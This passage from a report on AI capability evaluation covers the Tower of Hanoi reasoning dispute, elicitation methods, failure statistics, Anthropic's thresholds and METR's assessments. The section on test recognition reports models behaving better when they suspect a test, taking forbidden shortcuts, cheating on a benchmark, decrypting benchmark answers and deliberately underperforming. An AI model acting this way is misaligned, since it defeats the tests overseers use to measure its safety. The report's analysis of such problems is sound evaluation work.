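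### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about what failure shows began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Apple gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

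Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output, and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. The accuracy of all the reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell to almost zero once the puzzles were large enough. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

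A rebuttal, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes the failures to the answer format, which required models to list every move. It reports a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were instead asked to write a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. A list of all 32,767 moves would not have fit within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens, which allows fewer than two tokens per move.

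But the token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the models had about 250 tokens per move. It would only start to matter at 12 or 13 disks, where they had about 16 and 8 tokens per move.

A better explanation for the failures at eight disks is that longer solutions give a model more chances to slip. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. A low, constant error rate is enough to produce a steep collapse, but it doesn't explain all the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

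Shojaee and colleagues also put the method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same point. They took this as further evidence of a weakness in reasoning, because following a method should be easier than finding one. But the result also suggests that finding the method was not the main difficulty, and that the models seem to have had trouble carrying out hundreds of steps exactly. A person who can explain the method but loses her place at move 90 still understands the puzzle. The models' failure is the relevant result, however, for someone who needs a long procedure carried out without software.

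The rebuttal's test also has a weakness, because the models may have remembered a program for the Tower of Hanoi. Writing one is a standard exercise in programming courses. The models' success shows that they could produce a working program, but it is weak evidence that they could plan a solution to an unfamiliar puzzle.

Apple's better evidence came from River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so failure at that size is not evidence of inability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, and its attempts broke a rule after about four moves. Neither the output limit nor a slow accumulation of slips explains that. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model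 had seen few large examples of this puzzle in training. The rebuttal points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while other puzzles require searching among many possible moves. Under either explanation, the model has a real limitation in planning, at least in the conditions of the test.

Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which examines the same two puzzles, interprets this as a sign that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish and reduced their effort. If so, some of the failures on the largest puzzles weren't full attempts, and Harding and Sharadin's protocol might discard them.

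These models are all old now, and results for the strongest 2026 models on the same puzzles are scarce. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a later case study of one such failure in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which tried the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without extended reasoning. It made 22 legal moves, then put a large disk on a smaller one and continued with invalid moves until it stated at move 63 that it had finished. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and 63 with six.

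More recent systems can produce long, exact work when they have tools. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude had 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after computers had checked every step. The proof doesn't show that Claude could list a thousand disk moves without errors or tools, but it does show that Apple's result revealed little about what models with software and expert guidance would soon be able to do.

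### Elicitation, step by step

Before evaluators conclude that an AI system lacks an ability, they use elicitation to remove obstacles that might be hiding it. They usually start with the methods that need the fewest resources, and if the system keeps failing as they try more methods, the evidence that it lacks the ability grows stronger.

Changing the prompt is easy and can make a large difference. Models couldn't fit a full list of moves for the 15-disk puzzle in their output, but they nearly always succeeded when asked for a program instead. Failure with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of inability. Failure with many prompts that differ in wording and answer format makes it much less likely that the model merely misunderstood the question.

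Worked examples go further by showing the model what a good answer looks like. In Lampinen's experiment, a few examples raised models from below human performance to at least the human level. If a model still fails after seeing several good examples, the problem is probably that it can't produce such answers under those conditions, not that the task is unclear. It may still lack a tool or enough room to work.

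The gain from tools and scaffolds varies widely between tasks. Tools raised Claude Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about four points. For software repair, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimate from published scores that a weaker scaffold keeps only 53% of the performance of a better one. But their comparison also replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the difference is due to the model. When a model fails even with good tools, the tester can read the record of the run to see whether it used them properly, and to distinguish, for example, never opening the relevant file from reading it and misunderstanding it.

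Extra computing at run time lets a model write out more reasoning or make more attempts. Theoretical work cited by Millière and Rathkopf shows that a standard language model can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. They also describe an experimental model that can process a question repeatedly before it answers. It had to decide what was too big when someone making lamps from glow sticks needed larger jars. With the same weights and the same question, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more.

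For software repair, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a system with less reasoning keeps 90% of the score, which implies a gain of about 11% from the extra reasoning. However, the comparison also changed the model, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4. More reasoning doesn't always help. In a correction to its June 2026 system card, Anthropic noted that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high rather than maximum effort. Testers therefore need to try several settings. Failure is better evidence of inability if the score has stopped rising as the budget grows than if it is still rising when the budget runs out.

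Fine-tuning is the most intrusive method because it changes the model, and a success afterwards may come from an ability that the training created. The gains can be large. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a small model's self-assessment score from 0.51 to 0.80. If a model still fails after competent training on many good examples, the ability is probably absent or very hard to bring out. But poor training can itself cause a failure. The simplest method in the same study badly damaged the models' performance in mathematics.

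Google DeepMind has acknowledged that there is no clear point at which elicitation is sufficient. More funding alone would not solve this. If ten new prompts bring no improvement, an eleventh probably won't help much, but those failures are weaker evidence about a tool or training method that nobody has tried. Testers can reasonably stop when the methods available to them bring no further gain, and can report how much effort they made. Readers can then compare it with the effort that a customer or a criminal might make.

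### Published studies of weaker models

Many published studies stop well short of that point. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated a language model. For 12,668 of them, they compared the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time, using an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best, a gap about a third larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was also growing by about four points a year.

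The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was checked gave the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others, and an estimate that is too late makes the gap look too large. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But researchers who report their dates may be more careful about which models they use, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie between 3.52 points and the overall estimate.

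Settings were even harder to determine than dates. Only 21.2% of the papers on reasoning models disclosed in the full text whether reasoning was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical medical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads the abstract might reasonably conclude that no current system can diagnose patients.

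Several small disadvantages can add up to a large one. If each of nine settings reduces performance to 95% of its best level, and their effects are independent, together they reduce it to 0.95⁹, or about 63%. If each reduces it to 90%, the combined figure is only about 39%. Real settings interact, and a strength in one can compensate for a weakness in another, so these figures are only illustrative.

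The audit doesn't show that the papers' findings are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and a newer model might fail some of them too. A study of a cheap model is useful to a hospital that intends to buy that model. The mistake is to treat the model's failure as evidence about systems the researchers didn't test.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Even under fixed conditions, failures can't show that a success rate is exactly zero. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that 100 tries all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

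p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

or about 3%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, which means that if the true rate were any higher, a run of 100 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A convenient approximation for large n is that n failures with no success leave a rate of 3/n possible.

If the true success rate were at the upper limit of 3%, another 100 tries would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. A tester who has seen only failures therefore can't rule out that someone who repeats the whole exercise will very likely see a success.

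| Tries, all failed | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 more tries at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 25 | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

These chances are for the worst case that the failures allow. They aren't forecasts, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after 100 failures, put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 tries at about 50%. A tester who had good reason to think the model couldn't do the task would put it much lower.

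The table shows why failures on long tasks are hard to interpret. METR's collection has only five tasks that take people 16 hours or more, and a model that failed each of them once could still have a success rate of 45% on tasks of that kind. Apple made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and even where every attempt failed, the success rate could still be 11%. Running the same task many times gives a tighter limit on the success rate for that task but provides little evidence about others. A model might always fail one problem because of a single false belief and still solve most similar problems.

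However many times a model is tested, the calculated limit on its success rate applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a model fails 100 times with one prompt but would succeed 60% of the time with another. The limit calculated from those failures is correct for the first prompt but doesn't apply to the second. Testing a random sample of customers' prompts would support a conclusion about customers' prompts in general. It would not set an upper limit on the success rate with the best possible prompt, which a determined user might find and a random sample would probably miss.

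A test can also be too easy to produce the failures needed to set an upper limit on ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that these tasks could not set an upper limit and that it would need to develop harder ones.

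### Systems that recognise a test

These calculations also assume that the model tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. That assumption is less safe when the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or be detectable only in its internal activity.

Claude Mythos 5.2 has shown more evaluation awareness than other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the model's awareness to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more,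 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures don't show what the model would have chosen if it had not suspected a test. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The model might have behaved better than usual, behaved worse, or made a different but equally harmless choice.

A model's awareness that it is being tested directly threatens conclusions about propensity, because propensity is what a system does in ordinary use. Most safety tests measure propensity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than specific capabilities. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the 43% of transcripts where awareness affects its choices and misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The measured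 rate of misbehaviour will be 0.57 × 5%, or about 2.9%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use and misbehaves there at the same 5% rate, the test has understated the rate of misbehaviour by more than two-fifths.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. Adding one line that told the model the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative by peralice's own account, and it used one line in one artificial setting. Fable 5.2 also still cheated on a flawed Terminal-Bench task, so its good result on an obvious trap did not carry over to a less obvious one.

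By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised success substantially when the stated purpose was correct and lowered it substantially when it was wrong. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

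The two findings may be compatible. The line peralice added described the benchmark as a measure of agent behaviour, so it gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the test's purpose as well as its existence. The models and tasks also differed. Together, the results suggest that testers can't correct for awareness by assuming models always behave better when they suspect a test.

Test recognition is less of a problem for conclusions about capability, because a model that recognises a test and then solves a hard problem has still solved it. There are exceptions when recognising the test helps the model get the answers another way. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of hard web searches and decrypted its answers. This took skill, but it did not show the skill in finding obscure information that the benchmark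 was meant to measure.

A model's failure is misleading if the model withheld effort because it recognized that it was being tested. Evaluators have found that some models deliberately underperform in some tests, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions one such finding by Apollo Research about Meta's Muse Spark. A failure could also be misleading without any withheld effort if the model guessed wrong about the purpose of the test. For instance, it might mistake a programming test for a test of caution and decline to run a command that the task needed.

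If a model withholds effort whenever it recognises a test, even a thousand failures would limit only the estimate of its success rate on recognisable tests, leaving its success rate elsewhere unknown. Evaluators then need evidence from outside the tests, such as the model's record in its developer's everyday work. METR (2026) used both kinds of evidence to assess Mythos 5.2, combining its own tests with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of the company's researchers. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Everyday work can also understate a model's ability, because few people try every elicitation step before they give up and do the job themselves.

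## How safety evaluations turn test results into decisions

Evaluators who can't rule out an ability still have to decide what to do about the model, and how much doubt they can accept depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose safeguards would cost a developer £1 million in lost business and would prevent £100 million of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. The safeguards are worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. A company choosing software to total its invoices might lose about as much by wrongly buying a model as by wrongly rejecting it, so it should buy if the model can probably do the job.

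The same evidence can therefore justify different decisions. In the invoice example, a model that failed a well-designed test still had about a 5% chance of having the ability. That is low enough for the company to look elsewhere, but if the ability were dangerous, a 5% chance would be enough to justify the developer's safeguards, which become worthwhile at 1%.

A seller has to show that a system can do something, and can choose the examples. On the launch page for its 5.2 models, Anthropic reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. If the reports are accurate, the models can do these things, regardless of how many other attempts failed. A safety evaluator often has to show that a system can't do something, and a single overlooked success could overturn that conclusion. Often the same company does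 both, and it benefits from thorough elicitation when it advertises a model but may benefit from poor elicitation when it tests the model for danger.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. The lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons is CB-1. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

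Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators need tasks that stand in for parts of the threat, and a score on each that would worry them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used three sets of automated tasks:

| Task | Score that Anthropic counts as notable | Mythos 5.1's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
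| Designing DNA that would get past a supplier's safety screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |

The ordinary model refuses many such requests, and a refusal could be mistaken for inability. Anthropic therefore took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused.

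These scores don't show that a novice with the model could make a weapon. Answering virology questions is very different from doing laboratory work, and Anthropic doubts that its DNA test predicts whether a design would work biologically. The scoring may reject some valid designs and accept some useless ones, and the company plans to retire the test.

Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model crosses CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does. It screens conversations in real time, controls who is exempt from the screening, pays people who report ways to bypass it, and protects the model's weights from theft. With these measures, it considers the risk low but not negligible.

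Here, "meets the threshold" means roughly that Anthropic could not rule the ability out. The card's summary states more definitely that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The more cautious wording is a better guide to how dangerous the model is, but the decision about safeguards is the same either way.

### The inability argument

Treating a model as dangerous whenever there is doubt means applying safeguards that also block legitimate research. A developer who wants to avoid these safeguards needs a positive argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This argument may form part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

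Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) published a template for one in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, using cyberattacks as their example. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims about risk models (descriptions of how harm could come about), proxy tasks, test settings and results. Put as a single argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk models cover all the ways in which the system's hacking ability could cause unacceptable harm.
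2. A system that could cause harm in any of these ways could also do the corresponding proxy tasks.
3. The test settings would bring out the ability to do those tasks if the system had it.
4. The system fails the tasks.
5. So it lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm in these ways.

Performance evidence is directly relevant only to premise 4. No test of a model can show that the list of threats in premise 1 is complete. Its completeness depends on what security experts know about past attacks and can imagine about future ones.

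Premise 2 is safest when the proxy tasks are easier than the real task. A system that can't break into a small program with no defences probably can't break into a bank. But once a model can do the easy task, its developer loses this reason to believe it can't break into a bank, even though passing doesn't show that it can.

Premise 3 depends partly on performance, since testers can check whether better prompts or larger budgets still raise the score. It also depends on facts that perhaps only the developer knows. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks against underestimating the model relied on OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI confirmed that METR had not missed any important tools or elicitation methods, and that there was no special reason to expect the model to hide its abilities. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR asked Anthropic to complete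 a checklist of such assurances but could not publish the answers at the time.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose the failures in premise 4 are certain and each of the other three premises has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%. The system might lack the ability even if a premise is false, so the argument makes its conclusion at least 86% likely. That minimum is well below the 99% that the developer in the opening example would need.

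### The threshold for novel weapons

A model crosses Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold, although the model did well on both sets of automated proxy tests.

Dyno Therapeutics supplied the tests from unpublished data, which makes contamination unlikely. In one test, the model received RNA sequences with measured scores but no explanation of what the scores meant. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same test to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it, and the model had two hours of tool use and eight attempts.

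Anthropic had set two thresholds for this test, an average above the 75th percentile of the human participants and an average above the best participant. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both design and prediction, and on prediction it also exceeded the 90th percentile. One of its eight prediction attempts beat the best participant. It also passed Anthropic's threshold on the other test, which involved predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

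The model passed these tests, so Anthropic could not use them to argue that it lacked the abilities that worry the company. Passing does not establish that the model has those abilities, because Anthropic calls success on the tests "necessary but insufficient" for them. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the judgment of people who had worked with the model.

Biology experts tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Their median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4.

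The results of a second exercise are harder to reconcile with the verdict. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which reports were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist expertise.

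That result falls short of the CB-2 threshold, though it resembles the replacement of experts that CB-2 describes. The threshold concerns a small number of world-leading specialists, and the exercise compared generalists with ordinary specialists. Five teams are also too few to show much. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise did not test this.

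Anthropic based its verdict mainly on four weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it went along with weak plans until someone challenged it. It sometimes misreported the findings of published papers, and it proposed laboratory work that ignored the team's stated limits. Better prompts and scaffolds helped somewhat, but the model still rarely produced new ideas.

But the people in these exercises had generally used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are worse in that version than in the finished model. If so, the exercises understated the finished model's abilities. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version, but said the difference between the versions modestly reduced its confidence. It also restricted access to some biology research, as it had with Mythos 5, although its finding on CB-2 did not require this. In June, Anthropic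 had called the same finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Mowshowitz agrees that the later Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never said what result would have changed its conclusion. In that model's biology and rare-earths exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether an estimate of 30 days would have crossed the threshold.

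Anthropic has some reason not to name a single threshold score, since a model can pass one without being dangerous, as Mythos 5.1 arguably did with the RNA test. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier system card, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. But a company that weighs everything together can explain away each new result. Anthropic could reduce that worry by saying in advance which findings would count, such as a rating of 4 from two independent experts.

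### METR's summary on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has another threshold for AI systems that automate research and development, including AI research. It considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the automated tests Anthropic once used for this threshold, so it didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace its researchers mainly because staff had used it extensively in their own work and found it well short of that standard.

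Outside evaluators have also come to rely more on what the developer tells them. METR's 2026 summaries of its work on three Mythos models show this shift between June and September. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) said its own tests complemented its primary evidence, much of which came from Anthropic.

| Model | METR's own tests | Information from Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task | A small amount |
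| Mythos 5.1 (September) | A small number of tasks over ten working days | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Tests that included the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | A questionnaire and an interview |

METR stated its two main conclusions about Mythos 5.2 with different degrees of confidence. It said it believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on what Anthropic had told it and on the model's strong result in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A test can directly support this sort of conclusion because the conclusion is about what the model can do.

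METR was less sure of its other conclusion, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In June, METR had called Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It was willing to say so partly because Mythos 5 seemed roughly in line with earlier trends. Neither statement rules out a large speed-up, since a model could double the pace of research while people still made the important decisions.

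METR did this work under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. Its observations dated from 23 September, more than six weeks before publication. By then it had finished a much deeper study of Anthropic's research, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view. These summaries are also not certificates, since METR (2026) said in its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that its work was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

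### Trials with human users

Both thresholds depend partly on what people can do with a model's help, since weapons development and AI research both involve people using it. Randomised trials measure the effect of that help more directly than tests of the model alone. If people are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI, the two groups should be about equally skilled on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

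Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial for METR and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The programmers used early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

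METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a newer pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two models. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they got there about 1.8 times as fast.

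This figure is the gain from a better model, not the gain from having AI at all, which could be larger or smaller. It also comes from a single task whose result is easy to measure. If work of this kind takes up half of a researcher's time and the other half doesn't get any faster, a 1.8-fold speed-up on it makes the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast, because

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 1.8) ≈ 1.29

Trials on weapons are harder to design because testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Testers have to use harmless substitutes or stop at the planning stage, which again raises the question of whether the substitute represents the threat. Such trials also take a lot of work, and Anthropic may omit them for models that don't advance the state of the art.

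### Inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR looked for signs of faster research in Anthropic's own records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change.

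*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's composite of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. This estimate is rough, since other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow period before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look larger than it was. According to Lorica, the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

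METR also estimated, subjectively, that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration for October. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounted for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's stated test for dramatic acceleration is a sustained doubling attributable to AI, which on this simple calculation would require progress to be 2.25 times as fast overall. METR said it would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, so the evidence is compatible with either passing or failing that test.

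People who know the evidence well disagree about the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing an official METR finding, said that it appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). That view is easier to defend under the policy's own wording, which requires dramatic acceleration that is probably related to automation, than under the stricter test of a doubling caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

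This disagreement is partly about what the threshold means, and more testing would not settle that part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also records recent changes to the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, so findings from early 2026 and from the autumn may have been judged against different thresholds.

### The word of developers and staff

Much of the evidence about AI research comes from statements by people at the company. These are useful when the speaker has seen something that a test, or an outsider with access only to the model, would miss. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

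General impressions are much weaker evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this estimate very little weight. Even if it were accurate, staff would still have to wait for training runs to finish, and many of their extra experiments might lead nowhere.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up greatly before it was fully automated. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on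 Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of any public reports of the model automating a key field also supported it.

A developer's statement deserves more trust when someone could easily catch it if it were false. If a company says it did not train on a particular benchmark, a leaked record or a former employee could refute it. A statement that its model does "not seem close" to replacing senior researchers would be hard to disprove. Whether a statement is inconvenient for the developer is a weaker guide, because an apparently damaging admission can also help it. When Anthropic lowered its stated confidence about Mythos 5, it gave customers and regulators a reason to worry, but a claim that a model is dangerous can also be good publicity because it implies that the model is powerful.

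### Access and redactions

An evaluator who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to offend it, and sees only what the developer chooses to show. METR said of its 2025 review that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. In the later study at Anthropic, the company could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

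Published reports leave out even more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and it would apply most strongly to evidence that explains how AI speeds up research. But because of the redactions, readers can't check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

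The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with these estimates, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

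METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR say that the company had used its right to redact, and whether a finding depended on hidden evidence. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they are taking METR's word, but they cannot check the hidden evidence themselves. A second group with full access could reduce that reliance on METR by drawing its own conclusions from the same records. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the unredacted material.

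### Hacking in tests and in the world

Even an evaluator with full access has to judge how well laboratory tasks represent real danger. The public evidence on Mythos's hacking ability shows how these tasks can make a system seem either more or less dangerous than it is. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores, and that the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to disaster.

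Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a weakness and exploiting it as separate abilities. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had made the two models look equal because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

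Tests can also overstate what a model could do to a real target. ExploitGym, a benchmark in the index, gives the model a description of each weakness and switches off the standard defences. A real attacker would have to find the weakness and get past the defences.

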